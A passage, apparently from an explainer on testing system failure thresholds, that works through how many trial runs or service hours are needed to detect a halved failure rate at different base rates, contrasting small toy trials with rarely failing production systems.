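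| Systems in service | How often failures happen under real conditions | Failures are rare, and other things change along with the settings |

The rarer failures are, the more data a team needs to compare cutoffs. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new cutoff halves the failure rate, at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 200 runs per cutoff if the old rate is 20%, and about 2,300 if it is 2%. The trials with Skittles, Jenga and the maze had 10 to 50 runs per setting, enough to detect only very large effects. For a system in service that fails once in 100,000 hours, the same comparison would take nearly 5 million hours at each setting, and the system's traffic, software and users would have to stay much the same throughout.
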